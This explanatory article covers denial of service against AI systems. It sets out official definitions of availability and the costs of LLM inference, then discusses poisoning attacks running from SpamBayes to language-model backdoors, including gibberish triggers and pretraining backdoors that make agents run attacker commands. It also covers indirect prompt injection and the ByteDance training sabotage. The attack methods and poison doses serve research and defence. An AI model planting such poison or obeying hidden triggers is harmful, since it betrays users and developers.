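# Availability of AI systems: denial of service during training and during inference

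## What availability means for an AI system

Availability means that authorised users can access and use a system on demand. Security specialists group it with confidentiality, which means that information is kept from people with no right to it, and integrity, which means that information is accurate and complete. If thieves copy a hospital's patient records, the hospital has lost confidentiality. If somebody alters the records, it has lost integrity, and if doctors cannot open them when they need them, it has lost availability. A denial of service is a deliberate act that stops or delays authorised users' access to a system. The best-known kind is a flood of junk traffic that keeps real visitors from reaching a website. Accidents and faulty updates can also make a system unavailable.

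AI systems run on ordinary computers and networks, so they can be knocked out in the same ways as other computers. They also have weaknesses of their own. During training, when a model learns its parameters from data, an attacker who corrupts the data can ruin the model before anyone uses it. Training here includes later fine-tuning. During inference, when the trained model answers its users, some requests take far more computation than others, so an attacker may be able to tie up expensive hardware with fewer requests than a flood would need.

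### Three official definitions

The international definition comes from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), which publish standards jointly. The final draft of their overview standard 27000, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), describes information security as the preservation of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and defines each in a single line. The definition of availability is much older. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists the definitions used in official documents, and its *availability* entry traces this one to a 1989 standard.

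The American definition is set by law in Title 44 of the US Code. Its official text, govinfo's *Public Printing and Documents*, contains the definitions that govern information security in federal agencies. The third definition, which is specific to AI, comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems (AI 100-2 E2025). It uses the term "availability breakdown" and words the definition in three slightly different ways.

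| Source | Wording |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | "property of being accessible and usable on demand by an authorized entity" |
| US law, from govinfo | "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information" |
| Vassilev and colleagues, on predictive AI | deliberate interference that disrupts other users' "timely and reliable access to its services" |
| Vassilev and colleagues, on generative AI | an attacker's attempt to disrupt "timely and consistent access to its outputs or functionality" |
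| Vassilev and colleagues, glossary | disruption of "timely and reliable access to an AI system's outputs or functionality" |

These definitions mostly overlap, but their differences start to matter once the system is a model. The international wording includes "usable", so it could be argued that a model that promptly returns rubbish is unavailable. Its only reference to time is "on demand". The American wording adds timeliness and reliability. A glossary entry on the website synac.vercel.app marks a near-identical wording as deprecated because it mixes availability with reliability, which the entry treats as a different property. Its preferred wording measures access against the system's own performance specifications. Another wording on NIST's list requires service within "an acceptable period of time" but doesn't specify who decides what is acceptable. That omission matters for a chatbot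 that may take two seconds to answer one question and two minutes to answer another.

The AI-specific definitions differ on whether there has to be an attacker. The definition for predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast, such as spam filters) requires deliberate interference, and the one for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) also involves an attacker. The glossary entry mentions neither deliberate interference nor an attacker, though it places the term in the context of adversarial machine learning. In practice, the catalogue's scope settles the question, because Vassilev and colleagues leave out failures that come from design flaws with no adversary involved. A chatbot that goes down after a botched update is unavailable under the international and American definitions but falls outside the AI catalogue.

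### What NIST files under availability

For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues list poisoning attacks and energy-latency attacks. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data. In one variant, clean-label poisoning, the attacker can supply or alter examples but cannot choose their labels, as when an antivirus company labels files that strangers submit. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's parameters directly. This is a particular worry in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending in updates. In an energy-latency attack, the attacker needs only to send queries, which are designed to slow the model and make the hardware use more power and run hotter. These queries include sponge examples, which are inputs made to use far more time or energy than ordinary inputs of the same size.

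The catalogue classifies poisoning by how much of the model's behaviour it spoils. Poisoning is an attack on availability if it degrades the model on everything, so as to "effectively prevent its use", and an attack on integrity if it changes the answer only for a few chosen inputs or when a secret trigger is present. The catalogue therefore treats a sufficiently bad model as unavailable, which not every security specialist would accept.

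For generative AI, the listed attacks are data poisoning, prompt injection and indirect prompt injection. Prompt injection works because a language model receives both instructions and data as text through the same channel, so text meant as data can act as an instruction. In the indirect form, the attacker never interacts with the system, but plants text in a web page or document that the system will later read for someone else, who is often the victim. The attacker can use this text to make the model do a time-consuming task before it gets to the user's question, or to stop it from using a tool such as web search. The text can also make the model format its output so that other software cannot process it, or so that the answer comes back empty.

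The generative list does not name energy-latency attacks, although the catalogue's diagram of attacks on generative systems has an entry for increased computation, and planting a time-consuming task has much the same effect. The labels seem to partly reflect the order in which researchers studied the two kinds of system. They may also change, as NIST (2025) announced a plan to update the catalogue every year. Since June 2025, its web page for Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on the index page where the availability lists appear, but the diagrams and chapters agree with the classification described here.

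In the chapter on predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues write that an availability attack may begin at training or at deployment, their name for the inference stage, but that people typically feel its effects at deployment. They treat attacks on the platform that hosts a model as ordinary cybersecurity, outside their subject. That scope is sensible for a catalogue of attacks that exploit how models learn from data, but it leaves out a traffic flood against a chatbot's web servers, even though a user who sees an error message cannot tell which kind of attack caused it.

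### How a training run works

Training sets a model's parameters, which are numbers. A large language model has billions of them. In each update, the software runs the model on a batch of training examples, measures how far the results are from the target, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A training run is a very long series of these updates, and for a large model it occupies thousands of synchronized processors.

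A language model handles text as tokens, units that are often parts of words. In pre-training, the first and largest phase, the model learns to predict the next token in existing text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters might need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. To get this much text, developers collect it from all over the internet, including from sites that strangers can edit or buy. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses much smaller sets of carefully chosen material, such as example answers written by people and human judgements about which of two answers is better.

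A large training run can last for weeks and use so many machines that some will fail. The software therefore saves a checkpoint at intervals, a copy of the run from which it can restart. After a crash, the engineers go back to the latest checkpoint and lose only the work done since then. If the latest checkpoints are damaged too, the engineers have to go back further, possibly to the beginning. During training, the engineers are the system's authorised users, and they too can be denied its use.

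### One request through a language model

Suppose a user pastes a long contract into a chatbot and asks for a summary. Software turns the text into tokens, and the request waits until a processor has room for it. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) divides the request's total time into this wait and two phases of computation, called prefill and decode.

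In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, normally in one pass, and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it produces the rest one token at a time, with a full pass through the model for each, and each new token becomes input for the next step. This continues until the model generates the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of the answer. The length of the answer is unknown when the request arrives, and *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) includes this in its description of the problem. The operator can set an output cap, a fixed limit on the number of tokens for one request, but a cap low enough to stop every runaway answer will also cut off some long answers that users wanted.

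The request takes up memory the whole time. To choose the next token the model looks back at all the earlier ones, and recomputing them at every step would be hopelessly slow. Instead it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token at each layer of the network. Engineers call this store the KV cache. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, a survey of ways to manage it, give its size in bytes as

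$$2 \times L \times H \times D \times S \times b$$

where *L* is the number of layers, *H* the number of key-value heads (parallel units that each keep their own keys and values), *D* the length of each key or value, *S* the number of tokens so far and *b* the number of bytes per stored number. The 2 is there because keys and values are separate. For a model of the Llama 3.1 70B type, with 80 layers, 8 heads, a length of 128 and 2 bytes per number, this comes to 320 KiB per token. A prompt of 32,000 tokens or so then needs about 10 GiB, and one four times as long needs about 40 GiB. Smaller models need less. *Stream2LLM* (2026) puts the figure for an 8-billion-parameter model at about 4 GB for a 32,000-token request.

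For comparison, an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI processor, has 80 GiB of fast memory, and the model's parameters need memory too. Li and colleagues point out that a hundred simultaneous 32,000-token requests to the larger model would need close to 1 TiB for their caches alone.

### Many users on one processor

Operators share each processor among many users because giving each user a separate one, though it would avoid a lot of trouble, would be far too expensive. During decode, a processor spends most of its time fetching the model's parameters and the cache from memory and does relatively little arithmetic with them. Batching uses the same fetched parameters for many requests at once. *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation?* (2025) describes how this spreads the work of loading the model across requests. It also explains that in the simplest version, a fixed group of requests starts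 and finishes together, so a long request holds up the short ones. Continuous batching fixes this by letting requests join and leave the group while it is running.

Older serving systems often reserved a single continuous block of memory for each request, large enough for the longest answer it might get, and much of that memory went unused. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) introduced a method, adapted from operating systems, that allocates memory in small blocks as the answer grows. The paper's serving system, vLLM, handled two to four times as much traffic as the leading systems at the time.

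This efficiency comes from sharing, however, so one user's requests can delay another's. Under continuous batching, as Li and colleagues explain, requests of very different lengths draw on the same pool of memory blocks, and the system cannot take a block back while a request still depends on it. *Stream2LLM* describes two options for when the pool runs short, serving fewer requests at once or interrupting some to free their memory, and both make some users wait. Prefill can cause similar delays, but it strains the processor's arithmetic more than its memory. According to *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026), a single long prompt can saturate a processor.

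### Why one request costs more than another

The computation needed to process a prompt grows faster than the prompt's length. Agrawal and colleagues write that a 32,000-token prompt takes four times the computation of a 16,000-token one, though that is probably an upper limit. Li and colleagues describe computation as growing with the square of the length only for attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with one another, and the rest of the work grows in proportion to length. Doubling the prompt's length should therefore require between two and four times as much computation.

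The length of the answer can matter even more. Each decode step reads the entire cache, and each step also makes the cache one token longer. For a prompt of *S* tokens and an answer of *T* tokens, Li and colleagues count the total number of stored tokens read as

$$TS + \frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, an answer of 100 tokens requires about 105,000 of these reads, and an answer of 10,000 tokens requires about 60 million. The second answer is 100 times longer but requires about 570 times as many reads from the cache. The total work does not grow by quite that factor, since the cache is only part of what the processor has to fetch, but an attacker who can make answers longer still increases the work more than proportionally.

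Ordinary requests and answers also vary widely in length. Agrawal and colleagues tabulate public records of real requests from 2024. In the record of coding requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud, the median answer was 8 tokens long, while the longest 1% had at least 276. For conversations on Azure, the corresponding figures were 41 and 694. Prompts to the Chinese chatbot Kimi had a median of 6,345 tokens, and the longest 1% were above 61,000. These figures predate the wide use of reasoning models, which generate long working before they answer, so current answers are likely to be longer and more varied. An operator who blocked all requests that need a lot of computation would therefore block legitimate customers. Providers commonly charge by the token, so the cost of a request varies too.

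### Where an attack enters and whom it fails

The stage of entry is when an attacker acts, and the stage of harm is when users lose access. The two can differ. Someone who poisons training data enters at training, but the harm comes at inference, perhaps months later. A request designed to keep a model generating for as long as possible has both stages at inference, while sabotage that stops a training run has both at training.

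Attacks at training and attacks at inference are harder to separate when a system keeps learning while in use. Vassilev and colleagues describe systems that detect attacks on industrial plants. Engineers often retrain these detectors on data from the plant's own operation, so false signals fed into the running plant reach the current detector at inference and become training data for the next version.

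A user at the far end of any of this can be failed in five ways, and specialists dispute which of them count as failures of availability:

- **No answer.** The service is down, the request times out, or the reply comes back empty.
- **A late answer.** The first token may take too long to appear, or the text may arrive in fits and starts. Agrawal and colleagues give six tokens a second as typical reading speed, so anything slower leaves the reader waiting.
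- **A useless answer.** The reply arrives on time and is of no help, as when poisoning has wrecked the model behind it.
- **A refusal.** The system is running normally and turns down a legitimate request.
- **An unaffordable answer.** The system could reply, but whoever pays for it has run out of budget or has switched it off to stop the charges.

One attack can cause several of these at once. A request that makes a model generate text without stopping may delay other users' answers while it runs, prevent them if the memory pool fills up, and add to the operator's monthly bill.

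## Poisoned data that makes a model useless: spam filters in 2008, language models in 2025

Spam filters learn from the mail people receive, so anyone can add to their training data by sending mail. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an attacker could disable SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads, by controlling just 1% of the messages it learned from. Spammers usually try to get advertisements past a filter, but this attack makes the filter block legitimate mail until its owner gives up and switches it off.

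The researchers imagined an organisation that retrains SpamBayes every week or so on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker can write anything in the body of a message. The organisation always correctly labels the attacker's messages as spam, and the attack relies on this.

### One word's score before and after poisoning

SpamBayes counts how many spam messages and how many legitimate messages contain each word. For a word *w* it calculates

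$$P_S(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}$$

where $N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ are the numbers of each that contain the word. A word that appears only in legitimate mail scores 0, and a word that appears only in spam scores 1. A handful of sightings isn't much evidence, so the filter blends this figure with a prior guess *x*:

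$$f(w) = \frac{s}{s+N(w)}\,x + \frac{N(w)}{s+N(w)}\,P_S(w)$$

Here *N(w)* is the number of training messages that contain the word, and *s* sets how much weight the guess gets.

SpamBayes judges a new message by up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5. It combines their scores into one number between 0 and 1 with Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent pieces of evidence. By default, a message that scores 0.15 or less counts as legitimate, one that scores above 0.9 counts as spam, and anything in between is labeled "unsure". Nelson and colleagues regard "unsure" as nearly as bad as "spam" for a legitimate message, because the user then has to sort the messages by hand.

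Suppose the training set has 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and the word "syllabus" appears in 40 of the legitimate ones and 2 of the spam ones. Its raw score is 2/42, or about 0.05, which is strong evidence that a message is legitimate. The attacker now sends 101 messages stuffed with ordinary words, including "syllabus". The organisation correctly labels them as spam and retrains. The word now appears in 103 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score becomes

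$$P_S = \frac{103/5101}{103/5101 + 40/5000} \approx 0.72$$

The blending step hardly helps, since with *x* = 0.5 and *s* = 1 the final score still rises from 0.06 to 0.71. The scores of more common words change less. If "meeting" appears in 500 legitimate messages and 25 spam messages, its score also starts at about 0.05 but rises only to 0.20. The attack therefore does most of its damage through uncommon words, and most legitimate messages contain a few of them.

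Raising the score of any word never lowers the score of a message. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore include as many words as possible. Nelson and colleagues tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. The Usenet list worked better because it included slang and common misspellings.

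They trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and tried attacks that made up between 0.1% and 10% of the training set. At 1% (101 messages), the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. They judged that by that point most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter. An idealised attack containing every possible word quickly made the filter label all legitimate mail as spam.

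The 1% figure understates the attack's size because the attack messages were very long. When the Usenet attack made up 2% of the messages, it contained about 6.4 times as many words as the original training set. An administrator who sorted the mail by size would have noticed the attack messages.

A less noticeable version of the attack blocks only particular messages. A dishonest contractor, for example, might send spam containing the names of rival companies and their products, so that the filter hides the rivals' bids. The attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the target messages when the attacker sent 300 messages and correctly guessed only 30% of the words in the target. Nelson and colleagues call this an availability attack too, since the victim never sees the blocked mail. It would probably fall under integrity in NIST's catalogue, because it affects only a few chosen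 inputs.

### Rejecting mail that lowers accuracy

The researchers' main defence was Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. For each incoming message, RONI takes a sample of 20 training messages and trains the filter twice, with and without the new message. It compares the two versions' mistakes on 50 other messages, repeats the procedure with four more samples, and discards the new message if the average damage is large. Each dictionary-attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. With a cut-off between these figures, RONI discarded every attack message and kept all the ordinary spam, though the test included only 120 ordinary spam messages. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Van Gasse (2008) reported already doing something similar by intuition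 when training the filter by hand.

RONI fails against spam that targets one future message. Such spam has little effect on how the filter classifies the messages already in the training set, so the test does not detect it.

Another defence was to choose new cut-offs from the data each time the filter was retrained. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so the ranking of messages may not change much. With the new cut-offs, the filter no longer labelled any legitimate mail as spam. But it labelled almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack mail was only 1% of the training set, so users had to sort the spam themselves.

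### Choosing the worst possible training data

The dictionary attack takes advantage of one particular scoring formula. A more general approach is to work out which training examples would do the most damage to a given learner. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, write this as an optimisation problem with two levels:

$$\max_{D_p}\ L(D_v, w_*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_* \in \arg\min_{w}\ L(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\, w)$$

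*L* is the loss, a measure of the model's error. $D_{tr}$ is the clean training data, $D_p$ is the poison, and $D_v$ is a validation set of examples held back to test the model. In the right-hand part, which is ordinary training, the learner picks the parameters *w* that minimise its error on the clean data and the poison together. In the left-hand part, the attacker picks the poison that makes the resulting model as bad as possible on the validation set. The attacker can add at most ε times as many poisoned examples as there are clean ones.

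Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and has to anticipate the other's best response. The problem is hard because the attacker can't compare two sets of poisoned data without knowing what model each would produce after training.

Ten years earlier, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had solved a version of this problem for a simpler kind of model in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with a boundary, which training places to leave the widest possible margin on either side. If one training point moves slightly, the best boundary usually moves smoothly with it, so an attacker can calculate which way to push the point.

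The attacker copies an example from one class and gives the copy the wrong label. The attacker then retrains the model, calculates which change to the copy would raise the validation loss fastest, makes a small change in that direction, and repeats these steps until further changes barely raise the loss.

Biggio and colleagues tested this by training each model on 100 images of handwritten digits to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. In the runs they describe in detail, one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The optimised images looked like blends of the two digits. In one, the bottom of a 7 had straightened until it resembled a 1. Mislabelling an image without altering it did much less damage.

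One image in a training set of 100 is about 1% of the data, the same share that disabled SpamBayes. But the image attack was close to a worst case, because the attacker knew the learning algorithm and the whole training set, and 100 images is very few. The results also varied a lot from run to run.

### How much poison a deep network needs

Deep neural networks proved much harder to ruin in this way. Lu and colleagues explain that the older attacks either depend on mathematical properties that simple models have and deep networks lack, or take too long to compute. The attacker needs to know how each poisoned example would change the final parameters, and many of the older methods produced the examples one at a time. Lu and colleagues' method trains a second network to generate tens of thousands of poisoned examples at once, while taking the learner's response into account.

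It still didn't do much damage. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023), a follow-up by the same three researchers, reviewed the results. Adding 3% poisoned data lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, by 5.54 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The losses on handwritten digits were smaller. The table compares these accuracy losses, in percentage points, with those caused by changing the models' parameters directly, using an existing method that needs no poisoned data.

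| Model (handwritten digits) | Lost to 3% poisoned data | Lost to direct tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 22.55 |
| Small neural network | 1.50 | 20.03 |
| Convolutional network | 1.11 | 24.78 |

In each row, the tampering changed the parameters less overall than the poisoned data did, but it reduced accuracy by 8 to 22 times as much. An attacker who can edit parameters, as in the model poisoning that worries operators of federated learning, is therefore far more dangerous than one who can only contribute data.

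Lu and colleagues also asked whether better poison could close the gap, and found that for many classifiers there is a minimum dose. The argument is easiest to follow for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at some particular bad model. Training can only settle there if the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss changes as the parameters change, averages out to zero over all the data. The clean examples leave an average gradient *c*, measured along the direction of the bad model's parameters, and the poison has to cancel it. A poisoned example can contribute no less than about −0.28 in that direction, whatever it contains. Cancelling the clean gradient therefore requires

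$$\varepsilon \geq \frac{c}{0.28}$$

Below that share, no poison can produce the target model. The value of *c* is large when the target model is confidently wrong about the clean data, so more harmful models generally need more poison. Least-squares regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, has no such minimum, because one extreme enough example can outweigh any amount of clean data.

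A general loss of accuracy is also easy to detect. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning (2022)* notes that testing the trained model before accepting it would catch most attacks of this kind. Such testing takes little effort, but it needs data that the attacker hasn't touched, and it finds the problem only after training. The remedy for a spam filter is to delete the bad mail and retrain, but a large language model may need to be retrained from scratch, as *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda (2026)* points out.

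### General damage to language models

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how poison affects the overall quality of language models. They trained models with between 135 million and 1.3 billion parameters on web text, and mixed in conversations that broke off into gibberish or French. Then they tested the models on clean text. Their measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. A higher perplexity means worse predictions. The relative increase followed a power law,

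$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where ε is the share of poisoned tokens and the exponent *a* is not a whole number.

That exponent is surprising, because a simple argument predicts 2. Adding a little poison should shift the parameters in proportion to ε. A well-trained model is near a minimum of the clean loss, where the loss is almost flat, so the loss should rise with the square of the shift. Halder and colleagues propose that rare but informative examples in the training data break this argument. Their theory gives exponents below 2, which would mean that small doses do more harm than the simple argument suggests. Even so, they needed larger shares of poison than researchers who plant hidden behaviours.

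The same theory helps to explain the main weakness of robust training, which tries to learn well despite bad data. One approach is a trimmed loss. During training, the learner repeatedly sets aside the fraction α of examples that the current model fits worst, and minimises its error on the rest:

$$\min_{w}\ \min_{|S|=(1-\alpha)n}\ \sum_{i\in S} \ell_i(w)$$

Here *n* is the number of examples, *S* is the set the learner keeps, and $\ell_i$ is the error on example *i*. This removes a lot of crude poison, but legitimate examples can also be hard to fit, for instance if they are in an uncommon language or about an obscure subject. Halder and colleagues analyse a related method, which limits the influence of extreme examples without removing them. They find the same trade-off, in which a stricter limit lets in less poison but loses more information from rare examples.

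### Gibberish after a trigger phrase

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues, at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that one kind of attack needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents however much training data there is. The earlier results might suggest that the largest models are the safest, which would follow if an attacker needed a fixed share of the training data and so had to produce more poison as the data grew. The researchers planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In their main experiment, the trigger was a short, unusual phrase and the behaviour was to produce gibberish. Each poisoned document was ordinary text followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens.

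The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

To measure success, they gave each model 300 excerpts of clean text to continue, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. An increase of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack never worked reliably. With 250, it worked at every size. Anthropic's own account of the study charts the increases late in training:

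| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents | Approximate increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and its backdoor was at least as strong. Halving or doubling the amount of clean text also made little difference. The backdoor's strength depended on how many poisoned documents the model had already processed. In the two largest models, gibberish began to appear after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The smallest model needed about 150 to 250, so the number required is only nearly constant across model sizes.

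Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. When they planted the German backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through fine-tuning, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

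They suggest this is partly because larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data. Another likely reason is that the trigger almost never occurs in clean text, so almost nothing in the clean data contradicts the lesson that gibberish follows the trigger. If an attacker instead tries to make a model worse at everything, every clean example counteracts the poison, so the proportion of poisoned data matters.

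An attacker could easily poison a few hundred documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training set. That is roughly 1,700 times the share of poison in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Getting particular pages into a developer's training data is harder. Anthropic argues that this was always the main obstacle, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could add more poison by making that page longer. Developers also filter what they collect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* introduces HalfLife, a method for tracking whether text planted on web pages survives the crawling, extraction and filtering that turn the web into training data.

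### Triggers, larger models and later training

The backdoored models work normally until the trigger appears, so the attack is much narrower than the one on SpamBayes. To deny somebody the use of the model, the attacker also has to get the trigger into that person's prompt. Anthropic suggests that an attacker could do this by putting the trigger on certain websites, so that a model produces gibberish whenever it retrieves a page from them. Souly and colleagues call the backdoor attack a denial-of-service attack, although NIST's catalogue classes attacks that depend on a trigger as attacks on integrity.

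The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, which is small compared with leading commercial systems. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complicated behaviours such as writing insecure code.

Commercial models also go through a lot of further training before release, and Souly and colleagues tested its effect only on other backdoors. Continued pre-training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia. Fine-tuning on German questions with English answers reduced its success rate to almost zero, and in GPT-3.5 Turbo about 100 such examples brought it below 30%. For the gibberish backdoor, they cite Zhang and colleagues (2024), whose work suggests that it can survive fine-tuning. But Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data, a far larger share than 250 documents.

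A follow-up from October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), makes it harder to rely on later training to remove a backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues planted a different backdoor, which makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then gave the models three stages of clean training: fine-tuning on example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on computer tasks. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model still ran the planted command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts. The second and third stages did essentially nothing to reduce this rate, which had been 92.0% after the first.

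The backdoor was also stronger in larger models. With the same trigger, the two smaller models reached 13.1% and 51.9%. With the other trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5%, so the result depends heavily on the details of the attack.

The dose was 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens, far more than the roughly 420,000 in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used in the gibberish experiments. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses, down to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, and the largest model still sometimes ran the command at that dose. So about as much poison as in the 2025 study can still have some effect after realistic training, at least for this behaviour and model size.

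### Finding a few hundred documents

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models (2026)* sorts defences against poisoning into those that act before, during and after training. Defences that protect a spam filter mostly fail against a backdoor, because they rely on a drop in ordinary performance that a backdoor doesn't cause. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pre-training, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Souly and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between their backdoored Pythia model and the original.

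RONI would fail for the same reason. Even if a developer could afford to retrain a language model for each document, adding one of the 250 poisoned documents would probably have no measurable effect, since 100 together didn't reliably produce a backdoor.

Data cleaning, which removes suspicious documents before training, has a better chance against crude poison. Random tokens are very hard to predict, so a filter for improbable text might well catch them, and a trimmed loss might discard them during training. But the web is full of strange text that isn't malicious, and a strict filter would remove much of that too. Some of Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents also read like ordinary technical writing, which would make them much harder for a filter to detect.

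Developers who can't find the poison can try to dilute it with clean data. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that this does little against backdoors, and two studies from 2026 found mixed results for fine-tuning. *Phantom Transfer (2026)* reports that mixing in clean data can weaken poisoned fine-tuning data, as long as the defender has enough data they can trust. *Homeopathic Learning (2026)* found a case where dilution made the poison more effective. Its experiments kept 600 poisoned examples fixed and tested how often models showed a planted persona in connection with a particular name. With up to 1,000 clean examples of the same kind added, the rate was at most 8.3%. With 20,000, it was 71.9% for one model and 77.3% for another. But in smaller training sets with 4% poison, models almost never showed the persona when the rest was general instruction data. The kind of clean data may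 therefore matter as much as the amount, and a developer who doesn't know what the poison looks like has no obvious way to choose the right kind.

Anthropic nevertheless considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because attackers have to commit to their documents first, and defenders can then inspect both the data and the finished model. This advantage is greatest when defenders know what to look for. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the German backdoor in Pythia, but the researchers knew which behaviour to target because they had planted it themselves.

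## Sabotage of training runs at ByteDance, 2024

An attacker who can log in to the developers' machines can stop a training run or spoil its results. The developers then lose the use of their computers and of the unfinished model, so both the attack and the harm occur during training. With data poisoning, the harm comes later, when the finished model misbehaves. The best-known sabotage of a training run happened in 2024 at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok.

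### Rumours, company statements and a court ruling

In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had planted malicious code in ByteDance's training system. According to the rumours, the sabotage involved more than 8,000 processors and caused millions of dollars in losses. ByteDance responded that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with a research team's training tasks, but called claims of 8,000 processors and tens of millions of dollars in losses "seriously exaggerated". It also said the tampering hadn't affected its commercial projects, online business or large models. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports both the posts and the denial, though its headline presents a loss of $10 million as fact.

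In a notice on 5 November, ByteDance dated the tampering to June and July, according to Xu (2024) in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*. The reported motive was frustration over how the team allocated resources. ByteDance sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, and the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing accepted the case on 25 November. An unnamed insider said that the intern had repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the company's investigation, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages*.

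A first court ruling has since gone mostly against ByteDance. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), reported that the court ordered the former intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for an apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026. According to an earlier Ifeng article, *创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026), Bloomberg saw the ruling and reported that the former intern also forfeited all his wages. He says the 500,000 yuan is the sum of three years' wages and ByteDance's legal costs, so the two reports may describe the same money. The ruling doesn't support any of the large estimates of the damage.

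A Beijing court punished a cruder act more harshly, sentencing an algorithm engineer to five years and ten months in prison and ordering about 204,000 yuan in compensation. 每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026) describes this as the city's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. The engineer had deleted 89 terabytes of company data in 17 hours to make room for private work, according to 华龙网's *员工为干私活腾空间用代码17小时删光公司89TB数据，被判赔20.4万元* (2026).

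### Ten days or four months

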